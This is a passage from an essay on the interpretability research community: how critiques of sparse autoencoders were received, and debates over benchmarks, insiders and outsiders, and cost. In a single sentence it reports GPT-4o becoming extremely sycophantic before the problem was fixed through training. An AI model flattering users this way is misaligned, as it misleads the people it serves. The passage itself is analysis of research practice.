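The post was also closer to practical use than much of the earlier work. A company might want to detect harmful requests, whereas nobody needs an autoencoder for a network with random weights. This is a good reason to give the post more weight than the random baselines, but a weaker reason to give it more weight than AxBench, because steering a model is also practical. The team could also answer an objection that outsiders usually could not. When a published autoencoder does badly, its defenders can always say that a better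 one would have done well, but Google DeepMind had tried to build a better one and it still did worse than the linear probe.

Then there is the matter of who was speaking. A supporter who reports failure tells readers more than a sceptic does, and Bayes' rule shows why:

$$\frac{P(\text{weak} \mid \text{report})}{P(\text{useful} \mid \text{report})} = \frac{P(\text{weak})}{P(\text{useful})} \times \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{weak})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{useful})}$$

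Suppose a known sceptic would publish a critical report with probability 0.9 if the method were weak and 0.6 if it were useful. The report multiplies the odds that the method is weak by 1.5. A team that had spent a year building the method might publish one with probability 0.5 if it were weak and only 0.05 if it were useful, which multiplies the odds by 10. (The numbers are invented.)

This argument favours critics who had wanted the method to work, wherever they were employed, including the MIT students, who had hoped that autoencoders would win. But motives matter most when readers have to take a result on trust. AxBench tested public autoencoders that anyone could download, and someone who had checked its results would have had little reason to consider the authors' motives.

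### Which side of the line

The MIT study is hard to classify as insider or outsider criticism, because graduate students led it but Kantamneni's team included two Google DeepMind researchers. If it counts as an insiders' paper, insiders had published criticism by February; otherwise, the DeepMind post relied partly on outsiders' work. The 2023 patching critique, which Nanda supervised, came from an equally mixed team.

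AxBench and the Bristol paper more plausibly count as outside work, and the field did not exclude them. ICML gave AxBench a spotlight, and ICLR accepted the Bristol paper.

### Audience and money

Potts's claim is easier to believe because the laboratories have several advantages that do not depend on being right. In 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team had 17 people, ten of them hired in 2023, and it wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread that it represented "a significant fraction" of the positions in the field. A junior researcher who wanted such a job had good reason to follow what that team did.

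Anthropic can also publish ideas as soon as it has them. In the introduction to its June 2026 updates, it asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, some of which will never become papers. That label is honest and informal notes are useful, but hardly anyone outside a laboratory could publish half-finished experiments and expect the whole field to read them.

Early results can be overlooked even when nobody rejects them. In the discussion under Marks's exchange, a participant in the 2023 MATS programme recalled comparing simple ways of finding directions in a model. Linear probes classified well, but their directions could not steer the model. The difference between two groups' average activations worked well for both classifying and steering, which is roughly what AxBench found in 2025. The group did not emphasise these results and published them only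 as one figure in a much larger paper. In hindsight, the participant thought they deserved their own paper.

Cost is the other advantage. Potts's estimate for retraining Gemma Scope starts from a fifth of GPT-3's training compute, or about $6.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. An accelerator that performs $10^{14}$ operations a second would need 175,000 hours, which would cost $210,000 to $350,000 at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate excludes running the Gemma models and storing about 20 pebibytes of activations.

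Few university groups could pay that, but they didn't have to, because Google DeepMind had released the autoencoders. The expense limits who can build a large autoencoder much more than who can test one. It still protects the builders from criticism a little, because a critic who finds a fault in a public autoencoder cannot train a bigger one to see if the fault goes away.

### Olah and Jermyn's case against early benchmarks

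Shared benchmarks would let an unknown group's idea compete with a famous group's, but for most of 2024 sparse autoencoders had none that everyone accepted. The lack of benchmarks was partly deliberate. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argued that a young science should rely on close observation before measurement, much as biologists discovered cells long before doctors counted white blood cells.

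Olah and Jermyn's first worry is that a single number hides too much. The four small datasets in Anscombe's quartet have nearly identical means, standard deviations and correlations, but their plots look nothing alike. Researchers in a mature field know what their measures miss, whereas interpretability researchers may invent a measure, claim that it stands for some property, and measure it carefully, with error bars, though nobody has shown that it tracks the property. Olah and Jermyn call this a kind of cargo-cult science. They give an example from their own work on dictionary learning, where the summary statistics for one change to training looked promising until the team examined the features.

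Numbers are also most useful for choosing between a few known hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s who compared theories of why the sun shines would have missed nuclear physics, no matter how good the measurements were.

They offer the "signal of structure" in place of statistical significance, meaning a pattern so detailed that it can be neither noise nor an artefact of the instrument. On this view, cherry-picking is sometimes harmless. Robert Hooke's drawing of cells, for example, would have been convincing even if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

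Potts has some sympathy for this, having started out in linguistics, which still works that way. Noam Chomsky published *The Minimalist Program* in 1995, and linguists joke that it is still only a "program". But Potts objects that without benchmarks, popular groups get attention whatever they do, while everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. If an odd idea does well on a benchmark, people will probably look at it. He grants that benchmarks can also keep a field refining old ideas, but he thinks making new ones is an easy remedy. His group made AxBench in a few months with little money, and he thinks Anthropic could afford a new benchmark every week.

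The later evidence partly supports both sides. Average description scores were the kind of measure Olah and Jermyn warned about, and Chanin's audit showed that two of the standard tests were unreliable. But critics exposed these faults with controls and more measurement. Olah and Jermyn admit that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative work, and they note that some methods for explaining image models produce striking pictures whose structure comes mostly from the original image. The structure in an autoencoder's latents could likewise come mostly from the text. A random baseline is the obvious way to check, so Olah and Jermyn's own standard requires one.

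### Complaints from the neighbouring field

Academic researchers on language models had been through much of this before. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the history of two communities with similar aims and methods. One developed within natural language processing, where the BlackboxNLP workshop began in 2018. The other grew out of Chris Olah's work on image models and recruited many people worried about the dangers of AI. It began studying language models around 2021 without engaging the researchers already working on them.

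Until mid-2023, most of the newcomers' work appeared on blogs and forums, in chat groups or at invitation-only workshops. Some in that community opposed publishing at all because they feared it would help AI advance. The newcomers may have taken academics' absence from the forums for lack of interest, but many academics did not know the forums existed. When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, academics complained on social media that they were reinventing old tools. Jacob Andreas, for example, wrote that he was "excited" that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

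The dispute over probing is the most telling precedent. In 2018 and 2019, language researchers found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they began to demand proper baselines. The Bristol group made a similar demand for autoencoder research in 2025. Anyone who knew the older literature would have expected the problem. This supports a milder version of Potts's claim, that researchers in the field overlooked outside criticism because they had never read it.

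*Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, gives much the same account and includes the newcomers' defence that detailed mechanistic explanations offered deeper insight than the established methods. The two accounts differ on how the quarrel ended. According to the survey, academia has not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic", but Saphra and Wiegreffe saw more and more academics using it, partly because it had attracted students, funders and enthusiasm.

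### Stephen Casper's criticism

Stephen Casper of MIT, who was closer to the community, had complained about the same isolation in 2023. In a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, Casper wrote that interpretability researchers in AI safety worked in a few places, knew each other well, and often told newcomers to start projects instead of reading. Only four of the 21 subsections on methods in a survey Casper had co-written consisted largely of that community's work. Casper's main example was superposition. Machine learning researchers had studied tangled representations since at least 2012 under the name "entanglement", so two groups were working on the same problem using different terms.

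Replies to Casper's post were mixed. One reader agreed and pointed out that Geiger, Icard and Potts were missing, since their causal abstraction work looked close to a new method for testing circuits. Another downvoted the post, arguing that reinventing an idea can be worthwhile. A third thought Casper had stretched some of the parallels. Casper had discussed the draft with Olah and Nanda, whom it criticized.

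In May 2024, Casper turned to autoencoders. Before Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Casper had posted ten predictions about what its next paper on the subject would do. *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024), written on the day the paper came out, judged that it had done three of the ten. Casper gave the paper $1 - p$ points for each predicted thing it did and $-p$ for each it did not, where $p$ was the probability Casper had assigned. The total was −0.74, so the paper did less than Casper had expected. It showed interesting examples but did not compare autoencoders with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. Casper wanted a test that fixed a list of edits in advance and then tried rival methods on it. AxBench ran a very similar test eight months later.

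Casper also objected that Anthropic skipped peer review, promoted its results heavily, and might be doing "safety washing". Casper thought this had led to a policy memo from the investment firm a16z claiming that recent advances had solved AI's black-box problem. Several commenters thought this unfair because Anthropic had said plainly that much remained to be done, and the error was a16z's. Another commenter pointed out that an independent researcher could run many of the missing experiments, but not the one on a model of Claude's size. That commenter would be more inclined to agree with Casper if Anthropic made no real progress on checking the method within a year.

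Casper publicly asked for the right experiment ten months before the DeepMind post, but enthusiasm for autoencoders continued. This case fits Potts's account better than the others do. It also fits the view that people wait for results, because in May 2024 Casper had an argument but no numbers to support it.

### Where critics got a hearing

A LessWrong moderator added the DeepMind post to the forum's curated list, which moderators recommend to all readers. The moderator liked that the post reported negative results and admitted a deeper change of mind without overstating it. The choice shows that negative results were welcome, though these came from insiders.

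Other invitations went to critics. Casper and Geiger co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with Sharkey and colleagues, including staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The paper first appeared in January 2025, before the supposed turning point, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it that September. Geiger had also helped Nanda and others organise a workshop on mechanistic interpretability at ICML in 2024.

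In August 2025, Anthropic and Goodfire invited Potts to a meeting on the next five years of interpretability. In his discussion paper for the meeting, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Potts wrote that he still had no success story in AI safety to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, he wrote, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, and as far as the public knew, circuit analysis played no part. He advised the field to diversify away from safety. The invitation makes it hard to say that he was ignored, though it came after opinion had changed.

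How workshops treated criticism is less clear. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe several workshops but mention no policy for or against negative results. The papers that the workshops accepted are better evidence, and they include critical papers by Makelov's and Wu's groups. BlackboxNLP also invited mechanistic researchers to a panel in 2023, where they discussed the divide between the communities.

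### Whether opinion swung too far

In the DeepMind post, Smith and colleagues still expected autoencoders to have uses, so readers who gave up on the method entirely went further than the researchers had.

Many researchers did not give up on the method, including teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Peng and colleagues, who defended it as a tool for discovery. Forum posts did fall, but some of the fall may be a correction. If the field had put too much effort into one method, as Potts himself said in 2024, it should have reduced that effort.

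Potts's complaint is stronger when applied to interpretability as a whole. The DeepMind team's later post, in December 2025, made many people around him doubt the entire project. He thought the team had given complete reverse-engineering only about four years, when it might take 40, or even 400. Saphra and Wiegreffe had already written in October 2024 that the AI safety community might one day turn away from mechanistic interpretability, taking many researchers and some generous funding with it, and that others would probably continue the work.
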